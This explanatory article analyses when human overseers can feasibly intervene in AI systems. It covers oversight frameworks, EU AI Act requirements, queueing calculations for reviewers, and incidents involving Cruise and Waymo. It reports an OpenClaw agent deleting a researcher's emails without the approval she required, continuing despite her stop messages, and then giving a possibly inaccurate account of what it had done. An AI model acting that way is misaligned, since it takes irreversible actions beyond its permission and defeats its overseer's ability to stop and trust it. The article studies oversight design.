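# When can a person feasibly intervene in an AI system? Frequency, effort, time, cost and the risk of acting or not acting

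## What does it mean for an intervention to be feasible?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. The overseer is the person assigned to this work. An intervention is anything the overseer does that changes, stops, corrects or restricts what the system does. A radiologist who rewrites a report drafted by an AI tool and a manager who takes the tool out of service are both intervening. Organisations rely on oversight to catch errors that testing and technical safeguards miss, and the European Union's AI Act requires oversight for systems it classes as high-risk.

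The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, often because the organisation has designed the role badly or the person has too little control over the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic AI risks, names four conditions for real control: the reviewer has good enough evidence to judge by, has enough time to weigh it, is allowed to step in, and can change what happens. Without these conditions, approval is largely a formality.

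An intervention is feasible if it is available, fits the problem and can reduce the risk in the situation at hand. Pressing a working stop button is not a feasible intervention if it takes effect an hour too late.

### The oversight loop

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework around this idea. The preprint's contributors come from fields including computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar's report, *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), had already described oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risk sufficiently.

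The framework defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Somebody has to hold the role, so a colleague who happens to notice an error does not count as oversight. Gaube and her co-authors consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

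The work runs in a loop of four steps, which the paper illustrates with an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans.

1. Monitor. The radiologist compares the tool's output with the scan and notices a false alarm. This takes information that is accessible in time, an overseer who spots it and an overseer who reads it correctly.
2. Assess the risk. The radiologist judges how likely the error is to hurt the patient, and how badly.
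3. Decide. The radiologist chooses to override the tool. Doing nothing is also a possible decision at this step.
4. Intervene. The radiologist changes the report.

The loop then starts again, because the intervention has changed the situation and the overseer needs to see whether it worked. A failure at any earlier step can make the last step useless. For example, an easily edited report doesn't help if the radiologist never notices the false alarm. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats review and intervention as inseparable, and review as a precondition for continuous human control.

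*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) defines oversight more narrowly than Gaube and colleagues do. It reserves the word "control" for operational measures that act before or during the system's operation to prevent failures. Oversight then happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and it detects failures, repairs them or creates incentives to avoid them. Manheim and Homewood concede that oversight needs control if it aims to prevent harm. Under their definitions, the radiologist who corrects a report before anyone acts on it is arguably exercising control. The disagreement is partly about labels, but it matters in practice because an organisation can have excellent audits and still have no means of stopping anything while it happens. Gaube and colleagues' definition covers both kinds of work, so it is more convenient for asking when a person can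 intervene.

### What feasibility consists of

Gaube and colleagues define intervention feasibility as the extent to which possible interventions are available, are applicable and address the risk in the current situation. The last condition is easy to overlook. One of their example systems scores job applicants from recorded interviews, and it may score people lower if English is not their first language. A hiring manager can ignore one applicant's score, which deals with the risk to that applicant but does little about the bias in the other applicants' scores.

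They then name the characteristics that shape feasibility:

- Frequency is how often the situation requires an intervention.
- Effort is the mental load, time or physical resources that an intervention takes.
- Economic and reputational cost covers what the organisation loses through the intervention itself or through the delay that it causes.
- Priority is how urgent or critical the intervention is.
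- Risk is the harm or disruption that could follow from doing nothing or from intervening wrongly.
- Governing policies and processes are the rules that allow, forbid or prescribe an intervention, and the procedures that an overseer has to follow.

These factors overlap. Intervening often raises the total effort, and a slow approval procedure adds to the harm caused by delay. Time is not listed separately. The minutes an intervention takes count as effort and the urgency of the case counts as priority, so the overseer has to compare the two to find out whether the intervention can still arrive in time.

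Risk is unusual among these factors because it comes from both intervening and not intervening. An overseer may allow harm by leaving a faulty output alone, but overriding a correct output creates harm that the system would not have caused. The framework's most demanding form of effective oversight therefore requires people to intervene on wrong outputs and leave right ones alone, well enough that person and system together do better than either would separately.

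### Feasibility is not the same as capability

The framework has two preconditions for successful intervention, feasibility and oversight capability. Feasibility concerns the intervention and the situation, while oversight capability is whether the overseer has the authority, skill, willingness and understanding to act, and can coordinate with others who share the responsibility.

The distinction refines earlier work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposed four conditions for an effective overseer. The person must be able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), control their own actions (self-control) and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). The paper called a malfunctioning stop button a "pseudo-option" because the person only seems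 to have influence. In the later framework, a broken button is a problem of feasibility, and lacking permission to press it is a problem of capability.

A person can have the expertise and authority to intervene in an AI system and still have no feasible way to do it. Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, came close to this situation in February 2026, according to ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales. She had told her AI agent (software that carries out tasks by taking actions itself) to confirm with her before acting. The agent had been tested on a dummy inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent lost this instruction and started deleting her emails. Yue was highly qualified and had full authority over the inbox, but she had to switch off her computer to stop the deletion, and by then emails were already gone.

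In the opposite failure, people are able to stop the system but aren't allowed to. Suppose the head-scan tool begins to malfunction at night. The off switch works and suspending the tool would solve the problem, but hospital rules let only senior staff do so, and none of them is in the building or on call. Even people who have formal permission may not act. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the consultant Dan Leiva argues that nobody will push the red button if pushing it brings a penalty. This is only his opinion, but it fits the framework, which counts willingness as part of capability.

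The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Yue needed a better stop function, which more training would not have given her. A second off switch would not help the hospital at night, because it needs to change who is allowed to act.

EU law contains a similar division. As *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) explains, Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can override their output and stop them, while Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with sufficient authority. The match is rough because Article 14 also covers whether overseers can understand the system and stay alert to their tendency to trust it too much. These duties are not yet in force for many high-risk uses because a 2026 amendment moved the date for the systems listed in the Act's Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December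 2027.

### Three layers of oversight

Whether an intervention is feasible also depends on who intervenes and at what scale. Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, ideally before they cause harm. Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In their radiology case, different people act at each layer.

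| Layer | Who acts | What they can do | When they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The radiologist writing the report | Override the tool, correct the report, seek a second opinion | Immediately, case by case |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Suspend the tool, retrain it, limit where the hospital uses it | After weekly or monthly reviews, or after an incident |
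| Compliance | Regulators, compliance officers, accreditation bodies | Order retraining, restrict the tool's use, withdraw its approval | After periodic audits or serious incidents |

The radiology case study includes this timing but no figures on effort or cost. We can still rank the actions by what each involves. Correcting one report is part of a radiologist's ordinary day, takes one person and affects one patient. Suspending the tool should be rare, because it takes a decision by senior staff and leaves every radiologist in the department without the tool's help in spotting urgent scans. Withdrawing approval should be rarer still, because it requires a formal procedure with recorded evidence and reasons, and it can take the tool away from every hospital that uses it.

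So whether someone can intervene may depend on the layer, even at the same moment. Retraining might fix a recurring error but come too late for the patient now in the scanner. In the paper's air traffic control case, changes to a system often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use them. Real-time correction fixes only the current output. If a tool is becoming less accurate because the hospital has bought new scanners, radiologists can correct its reports every day without making the next report any better. They can, however, report the pattern to the systemic layer, which counts as an intervention in its own right under the framework.

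### What the framework leaves open

Gaube and colleagues list characteristics for an organisation to consider, but give little further guidance on feasibility. They do not weight the characteristics, so an organisation cannot use the list alone to decide whether a cheap intervention needed fifty times a day is more feasible than an expensive one needed once a year. They also do not specify how much effort or delay is too much, or how to measure either. According to Langer and colleagues, the seminar's working group on evaluation had already gone further towards measurement. It suggested recording how long interventions take to resolve a problem, how much mental load overseers carry and what oversight costs the organisation, though its summary gives no target values.

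The paper also includes a template, a form for documenting who oversees a system and how. Its entry on intervening covers the types of intervention and their timing: real-time, scheduled or conditional on some event. The entry has no line for effort, cost or the harm that a wrong intervention could do. Resource limits "affecting feasibility" appear elsewhere in the form, among the constraints on the overseeing organisation. An organisation could fill in every line and still not know whether its overseers can keep up. Manheim and Homewood's own documentation scheme addresses feasibility more directly, with a field called "Feasibility Conditions" for the assumptions that make a method of supervision viable, but it has no numbers either.

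The evidence for the template is thin. Sub-teams of the paper's own co-authors tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. They found that it helped them think through responsibilities, and in the hiring case it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the problem to the other. That is useful for a planning form, but the paper does not test whether organisations that use the template suffer less harm, even though less harm is its own standard for effective oversight.

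The air traffic control case describes infeasible oversight as "almost unheard of" in that field. It gives no figures for this, but it describes conditions that make the claim believable. Controllers have extensive training and may override the software immediately. Because nobody can pause an aircraft in flight, many organisations also keep a basic backup system with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely. However, the case also lists heavy workload as a way for oversight to fail.

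Manheim and Homewood stress that meaningful supervision is not always possible. They point out that some systems, such as the control of fuel injection in a car engine, run too fast for a person to supervise as they operate. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible where several AI models or agents interact.

### A refund agent with one reviewer

To put numbers on these characteristics, suppose an AI agent decides refunds. Each hour, 12 of its cases are flagged for human review, all at once. One reviewer handles them, taking 4 minutes per case on average. By default, meaning if no person acts, the payment goes out, and it becomes final after 30 minutes. One in five flagged payments is wrong.

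## Is there an intervention available that would address the problem?

The reviewer in the refund example can block a payment before it becomes final. That is enough if the agent has misread one customer's receipt. But if the agent misreads every receipt from a particular shop, blocking those payments won't stop it from misreading the next receipt. Somebody has to correct how the agent reads the receipts or take it off those cases. So we first need to know which interventions exist and what each of them can repair.

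### From correcting one output to withdrawing the system

| Intervention | What it can repair | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reject or correct one output | The current case, if nobody has acted on the output yet | Other cases with the same fault |
| Pause and resume | A passing hazard | A fault that is still there when the system resumes |
| Take over manually | A task that a person can do and the system can't | Later tasks, once the system is back in charge |
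| Change a threshold or rule | Errors that recur because a setting is wrong | Errors that come from the model or its data |
| Undo past actions | Reversible harm that the system has already done | Irreversible harm, or new errors if the system is still running |
| Suspend the system | Harm from further outputs | Harm from earlier outputs |
| Retrain or withdraw the system | A fault in the model itself | The case that revealed the fault |

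*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* illustrates the narrower options with a car that parks itself. If the driver sees a group of small children coming, she can halt the car and let it continue once they have passed. If the car is about to roll over the soil around a tree, she can take the wheel or tell the car to steer further from the tree this time. In each case the automation resumes by itself afterwards, so the driver can't forget to switch it back on. The chapter reserves the word "intervention" for temporary changes like these and ranks them by mental effort, with a simple stop requiring the least. Gaube and colleagues also count lasting changes such as retraining, which is the wider sense used here.

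Changing a threshold, unlike correcting a single output, also affects later outputs. The same chapter describes an AI system that monitors an industrial pump and recommends replacing it because the pressure fluctuates. If the plant operator suspects a false alarm, she can ignore the alert or raise the level of fluctuation that the system tolerates. A higher threshold will produce fewer false alarms, but it may also hide a real failure. To find out, she can check whether old warnings that proved correct would still have appeared under the new threshold.

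Suspension can also be partial. In the radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, the clinical lead suspends the tool only for the conditions where it has gone wrong, and a committee can limit its use to certain groups of patients. Sterz and colleagues mention another partial measure, slowing down the system's outputs so that the overseer can follow them.

Overseers often cannot make the broadest interventions themselves. A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool usually cannot retrain it, because the vendor controls the model. The hospital can stop using the tool and report the fault, but then it has to wait for the vendor. Gaube and her co-authors point out that effective intervention requires knowing how a system is developed and maintained across data sources, suppliers and layers of the model. Without that knowledge, an organisation may plan for a repair that only another company can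 carry out.

An intervention that is available in theory may not work in a given situation. It helps to check whether the overseer can reach the control, whether using it would act on the cause of the problem, and whether it would leave the system in a safe state.

### Can the overseer reach the control now?

In February 2026, Meta researcher Summer Yue's AI agent deleted her emails. She could watch the deletion on her phone but could not stop it from there. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that people can instruct through chat apps. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, Yue said the agent lost her instruction to wait for approval when it condensed a long session to make room for more, a process called compaction.

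On his blog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which a Meta director asks her AI agent what it is doing while it runs commands to trash her older emails. Verkkouutiset's *Metan johtaja liitti tekoälyagentin sähköpostiinsa* reports that she also typed the equivalents of "don't do that" and "stop, OpenClaw", and that she lost more than 200 emails. In the end she ran to her Mac mini and killed all the processes on it.

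OpenClaw treats a message as a stop command only if the whole message matches a phrase on a fixed list. It passes other messages to the agent as ordinary conversation, which is probably why the agent carried on when Yue told it to stop. Soon after the incident, OpenClaw (2026) extended the list to include "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that". Two of the new phrases are close to what Yue had reportedly typed, though her case may not have prompted the change.

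The longer list only partly solves this. A message such as "stop, and tell me what you've deleted" would presumably still not count as a stop command, because it contains more than the stop phrase. According to OpenClaw's *FAQ*, a message sent during a task normally guides the agent at its next step, and users must change a setting if they want every new message to abort the task. OpenClaw also warns in its documentation that guiding the agent this way does not abort tools that are already running. The *FAQ* tells users to ask the agent to kill any background processes it has started, so part of the stop procedure relies on the agent they are trying to stop.

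A control that works from outside the agent is more dependable. If OpenClaw used a login that Yue could revoke, she might have been able to cut off its access to her email account from her phone. The deletions would then have failed however the agent interpreted her messages. An organisation can check whether an overseer can reach the stop control when needed by testing it during a long task, with the overseer away from the desk and the agent not following instructions.

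### Does it act on the cause or only on a symptom?

Killing the processes stopped the deletions but did not fix their cause. The agent later told Yue that it had written a rule into its permanent memory file requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. If compaction erased the original instruction, keeping the rule in a separate file addresses that problem, but the agent may still fail to follow it. The agent also claimed to remember the original instruction and to have violated it, which does not fit Yue's explanation. A language model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence, so we can't settle the cause from this exchange. Removing the agent's permission to delete emails would work under either explanation.

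Overseers are often unsure what is causing a problem. Suppose a self-parking car keeps driving too close to trees. It may lack a sensor that could detect the soil around the tree, it may have a dirty camera, or it may misinterpret a good picture. Taking the wheel protects the tree in all three cases, but cleaning the camera prevents the next incident only if the camera was dirty. For this reason, *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* disagrees with the idea that drivers don't need to understand the automation as long as they can take over.

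Treating the symptom is the right first step when harm is under way. A reviewer who sees a wrong refund should block it, then look for the cause. If people have to keep making the same correction, the chapter recommends replacing or reconfiguring the system.

In the refund case, suppose the wrong payments turn out to have a common cause: the agent treats every late parcel as lost. The possible interventions then repair different parts of the problem:

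- Blocking a flagged payment saves that money but leaves the rule in place.
- Changing the rule prevents the same error in new cases but does not stop payments that the agent has already approved.
- Asking customers to return money deals with past payments, as far as the customers agree.

The organisation may need all three. It also has to check the source of the agent's data, because the fault may lie with a courier whose tracking system marks late parcels as lost. Changing the agent's rule would then only work around the bad data, and any other system that uses the same data would still make errors.

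### Does it leave the system in a safe state?

Stopping a system does not always make it safe. A patient who relies on an automated insulin pump still needs insulin after somebody switches it off. A robotaxi crash in San Francisco shows that even a manoeuvre designed for safety can cause serious harm.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. Then it pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. The pull-over was an automated response that no human overseer had ordered. The case shows what can go wrong when designers decide in advance which state is safe.

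*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the events from two outside reports that Cruise commissioned. The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and began moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, an error that Fortune (2024) also reported. The car was pulling over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that such a stop does not necessarily carry the lowest possible risk.

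Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within 5 seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over and came to rest after 8.8 seconds. The woman's trapped legs had made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car because of the abnormal movement, without recognising that a person was underneath. Had it not stopped, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

The Cruise car should have stayed where it was because a person was under it, although pulling over is sensible for a car that breaks down in a traffic lane. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for the remote staff, and that no vehicle should move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. His evidence is limited because one of the two reports he uses is heavily redacted,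 and he advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

Waiting can also be unsafe, as it is for a car stalled on a railway crossing. Which state is safe depends on the situation, so a stop procedure has to specify what happens to unfinished work and who takes over.

The refund agent has this problem in a milder form. If the reviewer switches off the agent, it will approve no further refunds, but the payments already in the queue will still go out by default after 30 minutes. Switching off the agent makes the situation worse if the reviewer then walks away, believing that the payments have stopped. A safe stop would also have to hold the queued payments.

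### Can the damage be undone?

An intervention that comes too late to prevent an action can still be useful if someone can reverse the action. How much they can reverse depends on what the system did.

An organisation can restore a deleted database if it has a separate copy. Suppose it makes a backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m. The backup restores everything except the last 15 hours of changes, which staff must recover from other records or enter again. This only works if the agent could not delete the backup as well. Practising the restoration beforehand also helps, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

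A sent payment is harder to reverse because someone else now has the money. The bank may be able to cancel the payment before it becomes final. After that, the organisation usually has to either ask the recipient to return the money or take legal steps to recover it. The recipient may refuse or may already have spent it.

Nobody can reliably take back a published secret, since deleting the page does not delete the copies other people have made. If the secret is a password, the owner can replace it so the old one stops working, then check whether anyone used it in the meantime. This limits the damage but does not restore secrecy. A patient whose diagnosis has leaked cannot do the same, because a diagnosis cannot be replaced.

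The details of an action can therefore matter more than its name. Yue's agent told her that it had "bulk-trashed and archived" her emails. Archived emails stay in the account, and email services commonly keep trashed messages for a while before erasing them. If the agent's description was accurate, she may have been able to get many of them back. She would have had far fewer options if the agent had permanently deleted them.

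Delayed execution uses the same principle. The system decides immediately, but the decision takes effect later, and an overseer can cancel it until then. In the refund example, a reviewer who spots an error after 20 minutes can block the payment, but one who spots it after 40 minutes has to ask the customer for the money back. If payments became final after two hours, the reviewer could still block the payment at 40 minutes, though customers with valid claims would wait longer for their refunds.

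A delay only helps if it comes before the step that causes the harm and somebody looks at the case before the delay ends. Hospital staff can correct an AI-generated report at any time, but if a surgeon has already operated because of it, the correction will not undo the operation.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes some of these considerations design requirements for high-risk systems. People overseeing such a system must be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. A button that cuts the power would not meet this requirement if the sudden loss of power created a new danger.

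The article requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts it on the market) can build measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using it to put in place. According to Sterz and colleagues, a factory robot that works next to people might need a stop button, whereas the overseer of a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report problems to the provider.

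Article 14 covers the safe-state test more directly than the other two. It implies reach, since a person who can't get to the stop button can't interrupt the system. It covers causes less fully, because an overseer could override a faulty output every day without anyone repairing the system. Other parts of the Act deal with causes. Article 26 obliges an organisation to suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall systems that do not comply with the Act.

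The 2026 amendment also postponed the requirements for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. These requirements apply from 2 August 2028, eight months after the requirements for Annex III uses such as hiring.

### Who is allowed to stop what?

An intervention can pass all three tests and still be unavailable because of an organisation's rules. There are often good reasons for such rules. The hospital lets only senior staff suspend the head-scan tool so that individual radiologists who disagree with it can't switch it off for the whole department.

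Dividing authority this way works only if reports of problems quickly get from one layer to the next. When a radiologist reports a problem to the systemic layer, someone there has to receive the report, understand it and have the authority to respond.

At Cruise, this chain broke down on the night of the crash. Remote contractors in Arizona had seen and heard the collision through the car's cameras and microphones. About 20 minutes later, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco classified it as minor, based on information from the remote centre, and did not raise it to the highest level until two hours after the crash. More than six hours after the crash, the crisis team received a message clearly stating that the car had dragged the pedestrian, and even then the information came from staff who had looked up the remote centre's data. Cruise had a written plan for such incidents, but Koopman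 recounts that staff did not follow it because it was "too manually intensive".

Better communication alone might not have been enough. Cruise's management could have intervened at the systemic layer by taking the fleet off the road while it investigated. It decided not to, and the chief executive justified this by calling the crash an extremely rare event. The cars stopped after an intervention at the compliance layer, when California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits on 24 October, about three weeks after the crash.

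Rules can also discourage interventions that they formally allow. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they don't think they can justify overriding it. Without any reports, though, the systemic layer would lack the records of overrides it needs to detect recurring errors. A short form with a few standard reasons might be a reasonable compromise.

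An organisation can also decide in advance when a stop is justified, so that the overseer doesn't have to seek permission during an emergency. Suppose the refund reviewer may block single payments but only a manager may suspend the agent. The reviewer notices the error with late parcels and calls the manager, who is in a meeting for an hour. By the end of the meeting, all the affected payments that were queued when the reviewer called have become final, except those the reviewer managed to block. The organisation could avoid this by letting the reviewer hold all payments until the manager is free to decide whether to suspend the agent.

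## How often will people have to intervene, and how many cases can they handle?

A reviewer who is allowed to block payments can block only the ones they have time to review. The refund reviewer takes 4 minutes per case on average, so they can handle at most 15 cases an hour. Whether that is enough depends on how many cases the organisation sends for review, which can be very different from how many mistakes the agent makes.

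### Errors, flags and changed outcomes

People tend to talk about how often a human "has to step in" as if this were one number. It helps to separate three:

- The error rate is the share of the system's outputs that are wrong.
- The flag rate is the share of outputs that go to a person for review.
- The change rate is the share of outputs that a person alters or stops.

Suppose the refund agent decides 2,000 refunds in ten hours and gets 40 of them wrong. An automatic check flags 120 cases, of which 24 are wrong. The other 16 wrong payments go out without review. The reviewer blocks 18 of the 24 wrong payments that were flagged and mistakenly blocks 3 correct ones. The error rate is 2%, the flag rate is 6% and the change rate is about 1%.

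The workload depends on the flag rate. Reviewing 120 cases takes eight hours, whether 24 of them are wrong or none are. The change rate is a poor measure of the agent's errors, because the reviewer doesn't see the payments that the automatic check let through. If the reviewer changed 21 outcomes, the agent could have made 21 mistakes or 200. To estimate the error rate, someone has to check a random sample of the payments that weren't flagged.

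Companies that run driverless vehicles publish few of these figures. In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often remote staff help their vehicles, and none would say, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Writing for the trucking company Aurora, Interiano (2026) said only that the frequency varies (*Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

The robotaxi company Waymo told the senator that it withheld the number of requests because a car may request advice even when it could confidently proceed, and because the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before a person answers. A count of requests would therefore exaggerate how often people change what the cars do. But outsiders would still need that count, and the time staff spend on each request, to judge whether Waymo has enough staff.

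### How long does a flagged case wait?

In the refund example as first described, each hour's 12 flagged cases arrived together. Suppose now that they arrive at random moments, still averaging 12 an hour. Suppose also that review times follow an exponential distribution, meaning many short reviews and a few very long ones, and that the reviewer takes cases in order of arrival, though another order may be better. Queueing theory then gives two short formulas, where λ is the number of cases arriving per hour and μ is the number the reviewer can handle per hour:

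Utilisation = λ / μ

Average time from flag to decision, in hours = 1 / (μ − λ)

With 12 cases arriving per hour and capacity for 15, utilisation is 80%. A case takes 20 minutes on average, including 16 minutes of waiting and 4 minutes of review.

| Flagged cases per hour | Utilisation | Average time from flag to decision | Average number of cases waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 2 |
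| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 4 |
| 13 | 87% | 30 minutes | 6.5 |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 14 |
| 16 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

Going from 12 to 14 cases an hour adds a sixth to the work but triples the delay, because cases arrive at random and sometimes bunch together. The reviewer falls behind during busy spells and catches up during quiet ones, and at 93% utilisation few quiet spells are left. Idle time in the morning doesn't help with a rush in the afternoon.

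Payments become final after 30 minutes. At 12 cases an hour, a case takes 20 minutes on average, but times vary widely and about 22% of cases take longer than 30 minutes, so the reviewer decides them after the money has gone. At 14 an hour, the share is about 61%.

At 16 an hour, the queue grows without limit only if the reviewer keeps working through payments that have already become final. If the reviewer sensibly skips those, the queue stops growing, but only because the default outcome applies to the cases the reviewer can't reach. A manager who looks only at the length of the queue could miss this.

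The figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took exactly 4 minutes, the average time at 12 cases an hour would be 12 minutes instead of 20. The formulas also give long-run averages, so a reviewer who starts the day with an empty queue has shorter delays at first. At 14 cases an hour, a single shift is too short for the average to reach 60 minutes.

Small changes have large effects when a reviewer is near capacity, whatever the exact assumptions. If reviews take 5 minutes instead of 4, capacity drops from 15 to 12 cases an hour, and a reviewer who was coping with 12 cases an hour no longer can. If a second reviewer works from the same queue at 14 cases an hour, the average time per case, including waiting, falls from 60 minutes to about 5. An organisation that plans for its reviewers to be busy all the time should therefore expect late interventions.

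### How many agents can one person look after?

Researchers who study teams of people and robots start from the number of machines one person can serve, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, roughly how long it can work well without attention. Interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it before it can carry on alone. A common form of the calculation is:

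Fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If each AI agent runs alone for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's time, one person can handle seven agents, because the person can serve six others while the first one runs.

Changing either time can change fan-out. If a clearer summary of the agent's work cuts the interaction from 5 minutes to 3, fan-out rises from 7 to 11, even though the agent is no more capable. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) likewise connected the time a person has free for other robots to both the robot's autonomy and the design of its interface.

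Seven is the maximum, though, and a poor staffing target. Seven agents that each need 5 minutes in every 35 take up all of the person's time. This works only if the agents need attention one after another at perfectly even intervals. If running times and interaction times vary at random with the same averages (again exponentially), an agent waits about 8 minutes on average for the person. The person is also idle almost a fifth of the time, when all seven agents are running.

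The formula also needs a typical neglect time, and some agents don't have one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, while the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. If each reply takes the user a minute, a 45-second turn gives a fan-out of less than two. A 45-minute turn gives 46, which isn't credible because checking 45 minutes of work probably takes more than a minute.

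Later researchers have added waiting times and the effects of switching attention between machines. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report that their model is more accurate than the commonly used ones based on neglect time. The simple version is still useful for ruling out plans. If it gives a fan-out of 7, one person will not be able to supervise 20 such agents.

### Simultaneous failures

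Both calculations assume that cases arise independently. This is reasonable for blurry receipts from different customers, but not when many cases have a common cause, such as a bad software update, a broken data feed or a power cut.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it can go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and that slow responses added to congestion in some cases.

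Waymo (2026) gave a more detailed timeline in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and responses took longer. Some cars stood still at dark intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or call them back to the depot.

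Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo vehicles that spent time in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help under the commission's definition. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining vehicles. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers' behaviour, and that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car needed help. The total therefore doesn't measure how often the cars made errors or how often people intervened.

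SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March 2026 that at least three Waymo vehicles had also hindered emergency services, delaying one ambulance by 40 minutes.

A single event that makes many cars need help at the same time can quickly use up spare staff capacity. Suppose ten remote staff support 400 cars and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. If each car sends one request an hour, the staff have 200 minutes of work an hour and 600 minutes in which to do it, so utilisation is 33%. Now suppose a blackout makes each car send a request after every 10 minutes of driving. If no car had to wait for an answer, the staff would have 1,200 minutes of work an hour, twice what they can do.

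This backlog levels off because waiting cars send no further requests. By then, each car stands still for about 10 minutes for every 10 minutes it drives, so about half the fleet is stationary at any moment, some cars possibly in the middle of an intersection.

It is unclear how close Waymo's staffing was to this limit. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. These figures date from February, two months after the blackout, and many of the 3,000 vehicles will be parked at any given moment. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined at the March hearing to give the ratio of remote staff to operating vehicles.

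More staff would have helped, but keeping enough people on duty for a citywide blackout means paying most of them to wait. Waymo mainly tried to reduce the number of requests instead. It can now mark a region as being in a blackout, which gives the cars more context, so they send fewer requests about dark traffic lights. It has also set up an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests so it can respond sooner. Fewer requests mean people check fewer crossings, so this is an improvement only if the cars handle dark lights well without confirmation. Waymo says they did so in the vast majority of cases that day.

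Answering requests faster may not clear a jam of robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody might have to free particular cars before the rest could move. Remote staff who treat each car as a separate case may have difficulty with this. An overseer at the systemic layer, who can see the whole street or pause the whole fleet, is better placed to intervene.

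The refund agent could fail in the same way. If a courier's tracking system goes down and the agent flags 12 payments at once, the reviewer finishes the last one after about 48 minutes, 18 minutes too late. When the same number of cases arrived at random over an hour, the average time from flag to finished review was 20 minutes.

### Do people notice the dangerous case?

A reviewer who has fallen behind can also catch up by reading less carefully. If the refund reviewer spends 2 minutes on each case instead of 4, capacity doubles to 30 cases an hour, and the average time from flag to decision is just over 4 minutes even when 16 cases arrive an hour. That average would be the same no matter how many wrong payments the reviewer let through.

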